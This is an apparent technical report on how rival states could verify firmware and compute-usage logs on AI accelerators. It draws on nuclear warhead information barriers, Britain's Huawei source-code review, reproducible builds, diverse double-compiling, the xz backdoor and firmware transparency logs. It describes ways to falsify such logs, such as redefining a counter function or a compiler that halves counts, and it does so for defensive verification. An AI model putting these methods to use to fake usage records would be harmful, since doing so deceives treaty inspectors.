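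MacArthur and colleagues describe two difficulties. The inspector has to make sure that nobody touches the selected copy between its selection and the measurement, inside a building that the host controls. Taken to extremes, this procedure becomes cumbersome and expensive. The joint test before the measurement is also hard to do properly. A convincing test would use a plutonium sample that the device had no advance information about, but the samples would weigh several kilograms and the host would handle them, so the host would almost certainly know which one was in the device.

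They also assume that both states want the agreement to work, and their paper does not cover cases where that isn't true. They expect restraint partly because most such treaties are reciprocal, so a state that hosts an inspection one month will carry one out the next. That would apply to AI agreements between states that both have large data centres. But a country with few accelerators would only ever be the inspector, so the other state would have less to fear from setting a bad example as host.

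### The host's hardware and the inspector's firmware

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent design that divides the machine between the two states. The design builds on an older Sandia system that separates a "red" side, which processes the secret measurements, from a "black" side, which communicates with the user. Only a non-sensitive result crosses from red to black. In the newer design, the host provides the red-side hardware, the inspector provides the firmware that runs on it, and each party provides its own black side.

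The host builds the hardware and the inspector writes the code, a split that roughly follows what each party fears. The host worries about leaks, which have to leave through some piece of hardware, such as a wire or an antenna, and it knows what hardware is there because it built it. The inspector worries about a false result, so it writes the code that computes the result.

The arrangement doesn't remove either fear entirely. The host might rig its processor to run the inspector's code incorrectly, although this is harder if the host hasn't seen the code in advance. The inspector might write code that hides a secret in the result it sends to the black side, although a result that is only pass or fail leaves little room for one.

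The split fits an AI accelerator less well, because a vendor rather than the host supplies the hardware. If an American inspector wrote the logging firmware for an H20 in China, the Chinese host would gain no protection against the hidden controls its regulator asked Nvidia about, and it would have a second foreign supplier to worry about. The split makes more sense where the host's own country designs the chips. Even then, the logging firmware would need its own small processor with no access to the rest of the chip's memory, and the boot ROM would have to accept the inspector's signing key for that processor alone.

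### An Apple IIe with a radiation detector

Kütt and Glaser tried to make the electronics simple enough for both sides to understand completely. An earlier device from the same group used a modern single-board computer and cost about $700 in parts. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, by Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser, acknowledges that the board's hardware design was not entirely public. For the next device, Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose 6502 processor was designed in the 1970s.

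The 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, while a current processor has billions. Enthusiasts have mapped its complete circuit from high-resolution photographs, and others have built a working replica from individual transistors. An inspector therefore has a reference design that neither state supplied. A processor this limited also has little room for hidden functions.

Kütt and Glaser argue that someone planting a backdoor in a processor in the 1970s would have had to anticipate a warhead detector whose hardware and software nobody had yet specified. That is implausible, but the argument applies only to chips that really are that old. Manufacturers still make the 6502, and a state could produce an altered one that looked old. Kütt and Glaser planned to compare chips with the known circuit by X-ray microscopy, or to find a way of confirming their age, but had done neither when they published.

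The device is a template system. When a gamma ray hits the detector, a crystal of sodium iodide, it produces a voltage pulse whose height indicates the ray's energy. An add-on card turns the height into a number, and the 6502 adds one to the matching channel out of 256. Welding rods containing thorium, wrapped around the detector, give off gamma rays of a known energy, which the program uses to calibrate the scale. After 262,144 pulses, the program merges the channels into 12 broad bins and compares them with the template:

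`χ² = Σ (M_i − T_i)² / T_i, for i = 1 to 12`

M_i is the number of pulses in bin i for the object under inspection, and T_i is the number in the template. The formula is the chi-squared test, which compares each difference with the variation expected from chance. An identical object would score about 11 on average if chance were the only cause of differences. Kütt and Glaser set the limit for passing at 100. If the pulses were spread evenly, each bin would hold about 21,800, and one bin would have to differ from the template by almost 7% to exceed the limit by itself.

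At 2,000 pulses a second, a rate the paper describes as typical for inspections, the count takes a little over two minutes. The paper reports two to three minutes overall. The whole program is about 4,000 bytes, thousands of times smaller than the firmware for Nvidia's GPU System Processor.

In the test, a cobalt-60 source represented the genuine warhead, and the same source with a weak caesium-137 source added represented a fake. Each was measured 150 times, and the two sets of scores were clearly distinct.

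The tests used laboratory sources, and a result on plutonium inside a warhead container would be much stronger evidence. Kütt and Glaser say the limit of 100 is arbitrary and negotiators would have to set it, since real warheads of the same type differ in age and manufacture. For safety, they also used a ready-made high-voltage module, which an inspector would have to examine or replace.

The prototype also has the leak that Tolk described. It stops after a fixed number of pulses, so anyone who times the measurement can estimate how strong the source is. A version for real inspections could hold back its result until a set time had passed.

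### How far the evidence goes

In their review of warhead verification, Yan and Glaser call hidden trapdoors and unknown side channels serious obstacles to adopting information barriers, and they find no common standards for designing one. Summaries of this field sometimes make the broader claim that there is no accepted method of proving an electronic system free of vulnerabilities, but it is not clear where that claim began.

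Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that, after thirty years, no device had both won a host's permission to measure classified items and given an inspector high confidence in the result. In 2024 Brotz and colleagues still described trust in the measurement system as a major challenge. The joint US-UK report is more optimistic, concluding that monitoring warheads is technically feasible. But a treaty lets those two countries share nuclear secrets, so a failed experiment would not have been a disaster for either.

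Rival states have not accepted the evidence so far, mostly for machines with far more hardware and software than the task needed. This does not show that proof is impossible. An inspector could plausibly check all 4,237 transistors and 4,000 bytes, and mathematical proofs about small programs have improved greatly, as the section on formally verified firmware explains.

Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by never recording the secret. Yan and Glaser describe a Princeton proposal in which neutrons pass through the warhead into non-electronic detectors. The host preloads the detectors with the negative of the expected image. If the warhead is genuine, the image and its negative cancel, and the inspector sees a blank result that contains no secret information. The method was still at the proof-of-principle stage when they wrote.

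### What carries over to a mass-produced chip

A treaty might need a few dozen warhead detectors, each used for minutes at a time while both sides watch. AI accelerators number in the hundreds of thousands and run for years in the host's buildings. Some of the techniques become easier at that scale.

| Technique | Use on an accelerator | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint specification and open source code | Good | One review covers every chip that runs the same firmware |
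| Random selection of duplicates | Good, if done before the chips process secrets | Spares are plentiful, and a laboratory can destroy some |
| Anonymous purchase | Partial | Few sellers and strict export rules make it hard to stay anonymous |
| Inspector's firmware on another party's hardware | Partial | The chip needs a separate logging processor |
| Guarding each device between checks | Poor | The inspector cannot watch every chip for years |
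| Vintage processor | Poor | It could store a log, but the count would still come from the modern chip |

The largest difference is in the last row. An inspector can help build a warhead detector, which sits outside the warhead, but the vendor that designed an accelerator also designed the usage counter inside it. The closest equivalent to an independent detector would be a meter outside the chip, for example on its power supply.

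The pass-or-fail display could also help check compliance with AI rules. A host that would not reveal its minute-by-minute counts might agree to show whether a training run had stayed below 10^25 operations. Both sides would have to fix that limit in advance. Otherwise, an inspector who chose a new limit for each question could use 20 answers to narrow the total to about a millionth of the original range.

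A training run uses thousands of chips, and no single chip records the total, so another machine would have to collect the signed counts and add them up. This machine would resemble a warhead detector much more than an AI chip does, because it could be small and stand in one room. The two states could design it together, choose it at random from identical copies and keep it under both their seals.

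## Britain's inspection of Huawei source code

Britain and Norway designed their warhead detector together, but an inspector of AI accelerators will usually have to judge a finished product that a foreign vendor designed alone. Britain had to do this with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone and broadband equipment. British engineers began reading Huawei's source code in a secure building in Oxfordshire in 2010, and an official board published annual reports on the work from 2015. The code was unrelated to usage logs, but the reports detail what the government learned from reading it and what it still could not establish ten years later.

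### A laboratory that Huawei paid for

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the centre and employed its staff, and ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BTs Chinese Kit* (2013) reports that it also paid all the costs. In June 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee warned of "Huawei effectively policing themselves". The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the National Security Adviser, says the committee wanted GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to employ the staff instead, or at least to have more say in choosing them.

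The adviser, Sir Kim Darroch, refused to move the staff of about 20 to GCHQ but let the agency direct all senior appointments, The Independent reported. The government set up an Oversight Board in early 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came from Huawei, the centre, government departments and telecoms operators. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed. Each year the Board reported to the National Security Adviser, who passed the findings to ministers and the parliamentary committee.

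Every permanent employee of the centre needed the same clearance as an intelligence officer. Recruits worked under escort until they received it, which typically took six months. Three of the centre's 2017 recruits failed the vetting and had to leave, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*.

Huawei's source code stayed in a building that British security officials had approved for sensitive work. Huawei's headquarters had separately approved the building to hold all of the company's source code. During the 2020 lockdowns, staff working from home could develop tools but could not examine Huawei's products.

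Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters, and the British government paid for the audit. They found no major concerns in the audits for 2017 to 2020. But the audit did not cover the quality of the technical work or whether the whole arrangement was wise. The centre's managers also depended on a letter from Huawei for their powers over money and hiring. The company was late in renewing that letter at the end of 2020, according to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021).

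### What the reviewers found

Until 2017 the Oversight Board concluded that the centre's work had "sufficiently mitigated" any risks to national security (*Huawei cyber security evaluation centre*, 2017). The following year it lowered this to "limited assurance", and it did not restore the earlier conclusion in the next three reports.

| Year of work | Product evaluations | Builds matched to source | The Board's conclusion |
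| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 27 | 1 product | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | Checks on pilot products unfinished | Limited assurance, no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | 8 builds | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | 8 builds | No overall improvement in quality |

The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019, so each product evaluation took very roughly one person-year, counting staff time spent on management, toolmaking and reviews of whole networks.

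In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. Many were basic flaws, such as default passwords, weak cryptography and unprotected memory in code that handles messages from the public network. The 2019 total was significantly higher, which the NCSC attributed to better detection and to a few badly written components.

The best measurements come from the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), which compares two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different releases, along with 304 partial copies. To fix a flaw in OpenSSL, an engineer would have had to find and repair every affected copy. In the newer version, Huawei had cut the complete copies to six and the partial ones to 17, but the software still appeared to contain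 code vulnerable to ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

The centre also counted calls to unsafe functions. The C function `memcpy` copies a given number of bytes without checking that they fit in the destination, so an attacker who controls the number may be able to overwrite neighbouring memory. Safe versions also take the size of the destination and do not write past its end. Huawei's own rules required the safe versions, but on one public-facing circuit board, about 11% of direct calls to `memcpy`-like functions and 22% of direct calls to text-copying functions used unsafe ones.

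Even these figures could be misleading, because some code that appeared to use a safe function did not. Reviewers found definitions of this form:

```
#define SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy(dest, destMax, src, count) \
        memcpy(dest, src, count)
```

The programmer writes the safe name and supplies the limit, `destMax`. Before compilation, this definition replaces the call with the unsafe function and discards the limit. The Board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice rather than correcting it. In the same way, someone could redefine `read_counter` in another file so that it returns half the true value, and a reviewer who read only the six-line logging program shown earlier would see nothing wrong.

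Many products also ran on an old operating system from another supplier, in which every program shared one area of memory, so a flaw in any program could expose all the others. The supplier ended mainstream support in 2020. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards, and they dealt with another 35% in 2020.

### Nine years trying to match source to binary

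To check the build link, the centre used a test it called binary equivalence. The centre would compile Huawei's source in Banbury and compare the result with the version Huawei had released from China. The two could differ, but someone had to be able to explain every difference.

The first attempt, in 2011, failed because the centre did not have all the source code. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the code for features that British operators had bought, according to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). The team may have done this innocently, to save work. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it in 2017, three months early. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

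With the full source available, the centre and Huawei tried to rebuild four products. After considerable work by both, one product, a broadband unit, compiled repeatably to the released version. British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have.

The main obstacle was that Huawei could not reliably recreate its own builds. A build depends on the compiler, its settings, the libraries and the state of the machine as well as on the source, and Huawei did not control these consistently. The centre found several problems:

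- The virtual machines (simulated computers) that compiled the code were not clean at the start, and many still held source files from earlier builds.
- Some compilers were non-deterministic, meaning that they could produce different binaries from the same source.
- Some tools optimised the code differently depending on settings elsewhere on the machine.
- Components with the same version number had significantly different contents.

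Each of these can make two untampered builds differ, and a reviewer has to work out whether a difference is accidental or comes from added code. The centre had described many of the problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings at the time. By the 2019 report, the Board doubted that the matching programme was worth continuing unless Huawei overhauled its whole build process.

Huawei then improved the process for some products, and the centre verified eight builds in 2019. The Board accepted that reviewers had inspected those specific products. However, it called the work a bespoke project for Britain and had no confidence that Huawei would keep it up. The company promised binary equivalence for officially released versions of all carrier products sold in Britain from December 2020. (The next section explains how software projects design their builds so that anyone can reproduce them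 exactly.)

Matching every product would also have taken a lot of work because Huawei shipped so many versions. In 2019, Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each separately. Huawei said the versions all came from one global product line, but the Board had seen no evidence of this and so could not rely on reviews done in other countries.

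### Defects and deliberate backdoors

In April 2019, Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, responded to the Board's latest report, in which the Board had said that the NCSC did not believe the defects the centre had found were the result of Chinese state interference. Huawei (2019) announced that the report confirmed there were no backdoors in its technology, a much broader claim than the Board's.

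The centre could not confirm Huawei's account. For most of the equipment in use, it could not show that the binary had been built from the source code it had read. Inspectors also cannot tell from source code why a programmer introduced a flaw. An unprotected block of memory in a public-facing program gives an attacker the same opening whether the programmer was careless or working for an intelligence service. A state that wanted access to Huawei's equipment could have used the existing defects without adding a backdoor.

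The centre's work provided much stronger evidence about engineering quality. It identified specific flaws, gave counts and compared versions, and Huawei accepted the criticism of its processes and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve them. An inspector of logging firmware could use this kind of evidence, because code that miscounts is unacceptable whatever its author intended. The host's fear of a hidden shutdown function is harder to address, since finding hundreds of flaws is weak evidence of what else might be in the code.

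The Board said that even limited assurance was possible only because the centre's work had made the defects in existing equipment fairly well understood. New products would be harder to judge. The Board's findings covered only equipment relevant to British national security, not Huawei products elsewhere.

### Why Britain removed Huawei anyway

On 14 July 2020 the government decided that operators had to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. The centre's findings were not the immediate reason, since ministers had decided in January to let Huawei supply part of the 5G network under restrictions, when the critical reports of 2018 and 2019 were already public. The Board had no input into either decision.

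In May 2020 the United States extended its export rules to more foreign-made products that depended on American technology, which threatened Huawei's supply of chips. The NCSC feared that as the components changed, neither it nor the centre could give sufficient assurance about some products. The centre had begun examining redesigned equipment in late 2019 and expected to need more people to analyse the hardware. The United States had also been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei, but it is hard to tell from published documents how much this pressure mattered.

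So the stated reason concerned whether Britain could verify future hardware. A similar problem could affect an AI agreement. If export controls force a vendor to change its chip supplier, inspectors may have to repeat their work on the silicon link even though the firmware source is the same.

### Kaspersky's and Microsoft's review programmes

Kaspersky, a Moscow antivirus company, opened its first transparency centre in Zurich in 2018, after the US government banned its software from federal computers. Governments and business customers can read source code and updates there, and Kaspersky says they can also compile the code and compare the result with the released product. That would let them check that the product was built from the code they read, a problem Britain spent nine years on, although they would have to do so in Kaspersky's building. In 2024 the US Commerce Department banned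 sales of the software. Kaspersky had offered independent verification of its products, but the department was mainly concerned about the Russian government's power over the company, including over future updates.

Microsoft's Government Security Program began in 2003, and Russia and China were early members. It lets participating governments read source code for Windows and other products, either online or at centres in cities such as Brussels and Beijing. China still barred Windows 8 from central government purchases in 2014. Unless a government can also build the code, it can inspect the source but can't confirm that the software it runs was built from that source.

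Neither programme published detailed reports like the Oversight Board's. A third country deciding whether to buy the software therefore learns that reviewers had access, but seldom what they found.

### Does source review help an attacker?

A government that reads source code to check for backdoors can also find flaws for its own spies to exploit. In 2017 Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let a company working for a Russian defence agency review the source code of ArcSight, software that the Pentagon used to detect intrusions. The American security firm Symantec had already stopped allowing such reviews because it thought they put its other customers at too much risk.

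Britain's arrangement carried the same risk for other countries. GCHQ protects British networks but also spies on foreign ones, and it learned of hundreds of flaws in equipment used around the world. In 2019, the centre temporarily withheld the full details of one nationally significant vulnerability from Huawei so that British operators could protect themselves first. That was reasonable for Britain, but Huawei's customers elsewhere had to wait longer for a repair.

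Source code makes flaws easier to find, particularly in a program of tens of megabytes, though defenders of source review rightly note that skilled attackers can find them in the binary alone. A better defence is that reviewers can report the flaws they find so that the vendor can repair them. From 2012, the centre normally reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, so Huawei could begin a repair at once. However, a reviewer who intends to exploit a flaw will not report it, and nobody else may know that the reviewer found it.

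Hewlett Packard Enterprise said that its staff had supervised the Russian review at a company site outside Russia and that no code had left the premises. Supervision stops a visitor from copying a large program, but the visitor can still remember a flaw that takes one sentence to describe. Reuters found no attack that such a review had made possible, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attacker would have little reason to reveal where it learned of the flaw.

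Running the logging firmware on the separate small processor suggested earlier would also reduce this danger. A flaw in that firmware might let someone falsify a log, but it would not give a foreign agency access to the host's model weights. The host, the inspector and independent researchers could all read the same few hundred lines of code, which would make it harder for any of them to keep a flaw secret. A later section describes paid audits of Caliptra, an open-source security block for data-centre chips.

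### Conditions an inspector should demand

Inspectors should ask for the complete source code, including other suppliers' libraries, definitions that change what function names mean, and features the customer has not bought. Before spending months reading the code, they should try to compile it, since a missing part will often stop the build. Britain's experience suggests that no chips should be installed until the build succeeds.

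The vendor has to supply the compiler, build scripts and settings with the source code. The inspector needs to run them on computers it bought itself, because the vendor could set up a machine it supplied to produce the expected answer. The inspector also needs to get test hardware independently of the vendor, both for the same reason and to avoid delays. Huawei missed the 12-week deadline for six of the nine hardware items that the centre requested in 2020. The Board found that this did no harm, but a vendor under political pressure could delay an inspection in the same way. An inspector that can take accelerators from the host's own stock does not have to wait for the vendor.

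The agreement has to give inspectors the freedom to publish from the start. The Oversight Board's rules barred members from disclosing confidential information without the owner's written consent, although the Board, whose members included Huawei executives, still published severe criticism. An inspector of AI chips could accept a delay while the vendor repairs a flaw, and could leave out trade secrets, but it should not need the vendor's permission to publish a conclusion or to decide what to examine. The rules gave the NCSC sole discretion over which products to examine, but in 2020 a contractual matter limited its choice in practice.

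Finally, the inspector needs every update before the host installs it. When Huawei repaired critical flaws in its broadband equipment in 2019, it added a command that switched off the product's secondary defences, and the centre found it only by examining the repair. With attestation, an inspector could reject log entries from firmware whose hash did not match a version it had reviewed. The agreement would still need an exception for urgent security repairs, perhaps letting the host run the new version for a few days while the inspector reads the changes.

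## Reproducible builds and the Armored Witness device

Huawei could not reliably recreate its own binaries because it did not control everything that went into a build. Free-software developers have worked on this problem since about 2013, and most of Debian, a Linux distribution, now compiles to identical bits on anybody's computer. Lamb (2025), in *free software activities in october 2025*, says the purpose is to let several third parties agree on whether a build was compromised. Two rival governments could use the same method on logging firmware, though they would also have to worry about the compiler and firmware versions they never see.

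### Two capitals compile the same source

Suppose Washington and Beijing both want to know whether the logging firmware a vendor ships comes from the source code it has shown them. They would proceed as follows:

1. The vendor publishes a recipe. It names the exact version of the source, the compiler and its version, every setting that affects the output, and the firmware hash the vendor obtained.
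2. Each capital hashes its copy of the source, so that both know they are reading and compiling the same text.
3. Each obtains the compiler from a supplier it chose and installs it on a clean computer with no network connection.
4. Each compiles the source and hashes the result with SHA-256, a standard hash function.
5. They compare their hashes with each other and with the vendor's.

If the hashes match, each government can rely on its own computer alone. The United States does not have to believe that China compiled anything, because it uses China's hash only to confirm that both are discussing the same file. Neither has to visit the other's building, whereas the warhead inspectors always had to.

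If the hashes differ, they don't show where the files differ. The Reproducible Builds project, which coordinates much of this work, maintains a tool called diffoscope that unpacks two files and locates the differences.

### Why identical source gives different binaries

Most mismatches are innocent, and the common ones have known remedies.

| Cause | How it reaches the binary | Usual remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
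| Timestamps | A tool writes the current time into the file | Set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, a variable that gives every tool the same fixed time |
| File paths | Debugging data records the folder that held the source | Build in an agreed folder, or have the compiler replace the path |
| Ordering | A tool takes files in whatever order the disk lists them | Sort the list first |
| Compiler version | Another version chooses different instructions | Fix the version and record the compiler's own hash |
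| Random values | A program inserts random bytes as it compiles | Remove them or fix the starting value |

The remedies work only if every tool in the chain supports them. In its April report, Reproducible Builds (2026) lists a patch to binutils, a basic set of programming tools, to make it use `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` when it writes a library file's header. The report also describes Rust programs that deliberately insert random bytes, meant to be secret, to defend against a denial-of-service attack. A developer pointed out that the bytes are not really secret, because most users receive these programs already compiled and anyone can read the bytes from the file.

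Inspectors should not accept even a small unexplained difference between builds, because a single changed instruction can halve a logged count. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, warns that it is extremely difficult to show that a difference is harmless when an adversary may have put it there.

The vendor's signature needs separate treatment, because nobody else has the private key to reproduce it. The simplest arrangement keeps it at the end of the file:

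`shipped file = code || signature`

Each government compares its own build with the code part of the firmware file, then checks the signature with the vendor's public key. It also needs to know which bytes the chip hashes for attestation. If the chip hashes the whole file, the government can attach the vendor's signature to its own build and hash the two together. The signature field should have a fixed length, and the chip must never run anything stored there.

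Keys can also prevent a build from being reproducible. According to Reproducible Builds, Arch Linux produced a bit-for-bit reproducible version of its Docker image (a ready-made system that users can start in isolation) in April 2026, but only by removing the package manager's keys, so the package manager doesn't work until the user supplies new ones.

### Reproducibility rates

In October 2025, Reproducible Builds tested the source packages in Debian's next release by building each one twice, under varied conditions, on ordinary 64-bit PC processors. The two builds matched for 36,285 of the 37,679 packages (96.3%) and differed for 2.0%. Another 1.3% did not compile.

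Debian's other service is closer to an inspector's job, because it tries to recreate the binaries that Debian ships, using records of the original build environment. In May 2026, Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that the service had reproduced over 98% of these binaries on every type of processor. That month, Debian began blocking new packages that nobody can reproduce and updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible, according to its *bits from the release team* (2026). Developers can ask for an exception.

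NixOS, another Linux distribution, has somewhat lower published figures. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt packages from versions of its collection dating from 2017 to 2023. Between 69% and 91% matched bit for bit, and the rate improved over time. Embedded dates caused about 15% of the failures.

These percentages give a small game the same weight as a compiler, and they don't measure whether any package is safe. But they show that Huawei's difficulties were not inherent in large software. An inspector needs only one program to match exactly, and a few hundred lines of code with no outside libraries should be much easier to reproduce than a Linux distribution.

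Users can also make rebuilding a condition of installation. Debian has a plug-in for its package installer that lets users require a minimum number of independent confirmations. A treaty could set a similar rule for firmware.

### Thompson's compiler attack

Two governments that build the firmware with the same compromised compiler will get the same compromised binary. Karger and Schell described this danger in a security evaluation of Multics, an early operating system, for the US Air Force. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, made it famous in his 1984 Turing Award lecture.

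Thompson changed a C compiler so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. He then added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. After compiling this version once, he could restore the compiler's original source. Someone reading that source would find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered binary would produce another altered binary.

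Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed. He also altered the disassembler, the tool that might have revealed the extra instructions. The malicious compiler never left Bell Labs.

An attacker could do the same to the one-counter program. The compiler would recognise `delta = now - last` and add one instruction that halves the result by shifting it right one bit. Washington, Beijing and the vendor would all get the same hash, and the chip would correctly attest it.

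### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler worked out a test for this attack, based on a short 1998 posting by Henry Spencer. The test requires the suspect compiler A, its supposed source code s, and an unrelated compiler T.

```
check  = compile s with A
stage1 = compile s with T
stage2 = compile s with stage1
pass if stage2 is identical to A
```

The `check` line confirms that A can reproduce itself. If it can't, some part of the build is uncontrolled, and that alone will make the test fail. An altered compiler can still pass this check, as Thompson's did.

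The binary `stage1` will normally look quite different from A, because T generates different machine instructions. But if s is the source of A, `stage1` and A are the same program in two forms and should give identical output for identical input. So when `stage1` compiles s, it should produce A, bit for bit. A never runs during the last two compilations, so it cannot insert anything.

The result depends on several assumptions:

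- T understands the language in s the way A's developers intended.
- The settings and libraries that affect the output are the same.
- The compiler gives the same output every time it gets the same input.
- Neither T nor the computer it runs on contains a hidden change that would affect this result in the same way.

The last assumption is weaker than full trust. T may be slow, buggy or even malicious towards other programs. Wheeler suggests choosing a compiler by different developers, preferably older than A, and running it on a different kind of processor. Rival governments can also each choose their own T independently. A match would then mislead both only if an attacker had planted the same change in both chosen compilers.

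A match proves that this particular binary corresponds to this source. The source may still contain a backdoor, and other copies of the compiler may still differ. A mismatch doesn't necessarily indicate a backdoor. When Wheeler tried the method on tcc, a small compiler, he ran into problems with how it handled 8-bit values and certain decimal constants. His dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009), added a formal proof and applied the method to a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler and to GCC, the compiler used for much of the world's free software.

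If the compiler test is applied carelessly, an attacker has two obvious ways around it. The attacker could hide the change in an assembler, a linker or the operating system, so Wheeler would treat these as part of compiler A and rebuild them too. The attacker could also put malicious code in the source for one release and remove it in the next, hoping that nobody reads the source of the compromised release. The governments would have to repeat the test for every compiler version they adopt.

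The source code doesn't have to be public, because, as Wheeler notes, a government agency could run the test on a proprietary compiler and publish only the hashes. That could suit a chip vendor with its own compiler, although a foreign government would want to run the test itself.

### Building a compiler from 357 bytes

Another approach is to start with no compiler. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, a package manager, announced that they could build more than 22,000 packages starting from a 357-byte program called hex0, which reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file and writes the corresponding bytes. Hex0 is less than a tenth of the size of the Apple IIe warhead program, and a specialist can check every byte by hand.

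Each program in the chain then compiles the next. Guix uses hex0 to build a slightly more capable assembler, then a simple C compiler, then a program called Mes that contains a better one. Mes compiles tcc, and tcc compiles an old release of GCC. The release has to be old because current versions of GCC need a C++ compiler, which the earlier programs don't provide. Older versions of GCC then compile newer ones, up to a modern release.

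One has to trust more than the seed. In the 2023 version, the chain still ran on a prebuilt Linux kernel, and a prebuilt interpreter managed the steps. A related project, live-bootstrap, aims to build the kernel from source as well. Both need a processor that works correctly. People also have to read the source code at each step, including the enormous compilers near the end.

The two methods work well together for logging firmware. One government could bootstrap its compiler from hex0 while the other checked its compiler with diverse double-compiling, and both should get the same firmware hash.

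### The xz backdoor

None of this helps if the source is malicious. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz, a compression program whose library many Linux systems load into their login server. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to xz for more than two years, become a maintainer, and released two versions with a backdoor. The backdoor would have let the holder of a particular private key run commands on affected servers.

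The attacker hid the malicious code in files that looked like damaged test data. An altered build script extracted it during compilation. That script was in the downloadable release package but not in the public repository where developers read the code.

Anyone who compiled the release package correctly would have built the backdoor into the result. Ten countries could have compared hashes and found that they all matched, and using a compiler bootstrapped from hex0 would not have removed the backdoor. Development versions of Debian and Fedora had already included the affected releases, though their main stable versions had not.

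Building from the repository would have left out the script and produced a harmless library, so comparing the two builds would have exposed the attack. The recipe for logging firmware should therefore name the exact repository version that reviewers read. Reviewers also need to examine the build scripts and reject any file a person cannot read. The British reviewers who found redefined function names in Huawei's code learned much the same thing.

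### Transparency logs for firmware

A reproducible build lets an inspector check only the firmware versions they know about. The vendor can still sign another version and send it to a single customer. Google aims to prevent this with firmware transparency, a design in which devices install or start firmware only if the publisher has made it discoverable in a public log. According to Google, the publisher, the devices and independent researchers then all have access to the same list.

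The log uses a tree of hashes. Suppose it has four entries with hashes a, b, c and d. The operator computes:

`root = H( H(a || b) || H(c || d) )`

The operator signs the root and the number of entries, and the signed statement is called a checkpoint. To prove that c is in the log, the operator supplies d and H(a || b). The device hashes these with c and checks that the result matches the signed root. For a log with a million entries, such a proof needs about 20 hashes. Another short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

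An attacker who steals the firmware signing key can still sign a malicious version, but devices will refuse it unless the attacker publishes it in a public log. Google's *Binary Transparency* mentions stolen signing keys as one reason for the design. Google already publishes such a log for the factory software of its Pixel 6 and later phones, according to *Pixel Binary Transparency*.

The operator could cheat by keeping two logs and showing one to Washington and the other to Beijing. Witnesses exist to prevent this split view. A witness stores the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only after verifying that the new log extends the old one. It doesn't examine the entries, so someone else has to check the firmware itself.

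### Inside Armored Witness

Armored Witness is a small device that does this signing. The TrustFabric team at Google built it, and it logs its own firmware in the way described above. The team's site for this work, transparency.dev, lists two supported boards for the bootloader. Both are models of the USB armory, a tiny open-hardware computer, and use processors from NXP's i.MX6 family.

The team wrote the firmware in Go, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. TamaGo, a modified version of Go, lets the firmware run directly on the processor without an operating system such as Linux. The firmware's three main parts are a bootloader, a secure monitor that the team calls the OS, and an applet that does the witnessing.

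ArmoredWitness' *Transparency* gives an example log entry that identifies the source version by its hash, specifies TamaGo 1.22.0, lists 11 build settings, and ends with the SHA-256 hash of the resulting binary. Some settings are public keys that the build places inside the binary, so an outsider needs them to reproduce the hash. The team's build system signs the entry. A program called `verify_build` watches the log, rebuilds each new entry from this information, and reports whether the hashes match.

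The device checks updates itself. Along with the new firmware it receives the log entry, the entry's position, a checkpoint and a proof. It then confirms that:

1. the expected log operator signed the checkpoint;
2. the proof leads from the entry to the root in that checkpoint;
3. the firmware has the hash that the entry states.

The device rejects the update if any check fails. It stores the proof next to the firmware so that it can recheck the proof at every start without a network connection. The bootloader checks the OS, and the OS checks the applet. For rollback protection, a secure area of the storage chip holds the number of the highest version that has started successfully.

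The updater cannot replace the bootloader. Someone has to flip a small switch on the bottom of the device to start the recovery software, so the custodian should notice. Custodians can also run a tool called `verify`, which reads the firmware out of the device's storage and looks for it in the public log.

### Trust that remains

The log covers every piece of firmware except the boot ROM, which NXP built into the processor. An altered ROM could start different code while leaving clean files in storage for the `verify` tool to check. Pinning the TamaGo version makes the build reproducible, but a Thompson-style backdoor in that compiler would be reproduced in every build. Someone must also have reviewed the source code, and the example applet is about 17 megabytes, more than 4,000 times the size of the Apple IIe program.

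The three update checks listed above also leave a gap, because they require the log operator's signature but no signatures from other witnesses. Someone with both the firmware keys and the log key could create a private log, put a malicious version in it and pass one device's checks. A custodian who later ran `verify` against the public log would find the entry missing. For AI chips, it would be safer to require the witnesses' signatures before installation.

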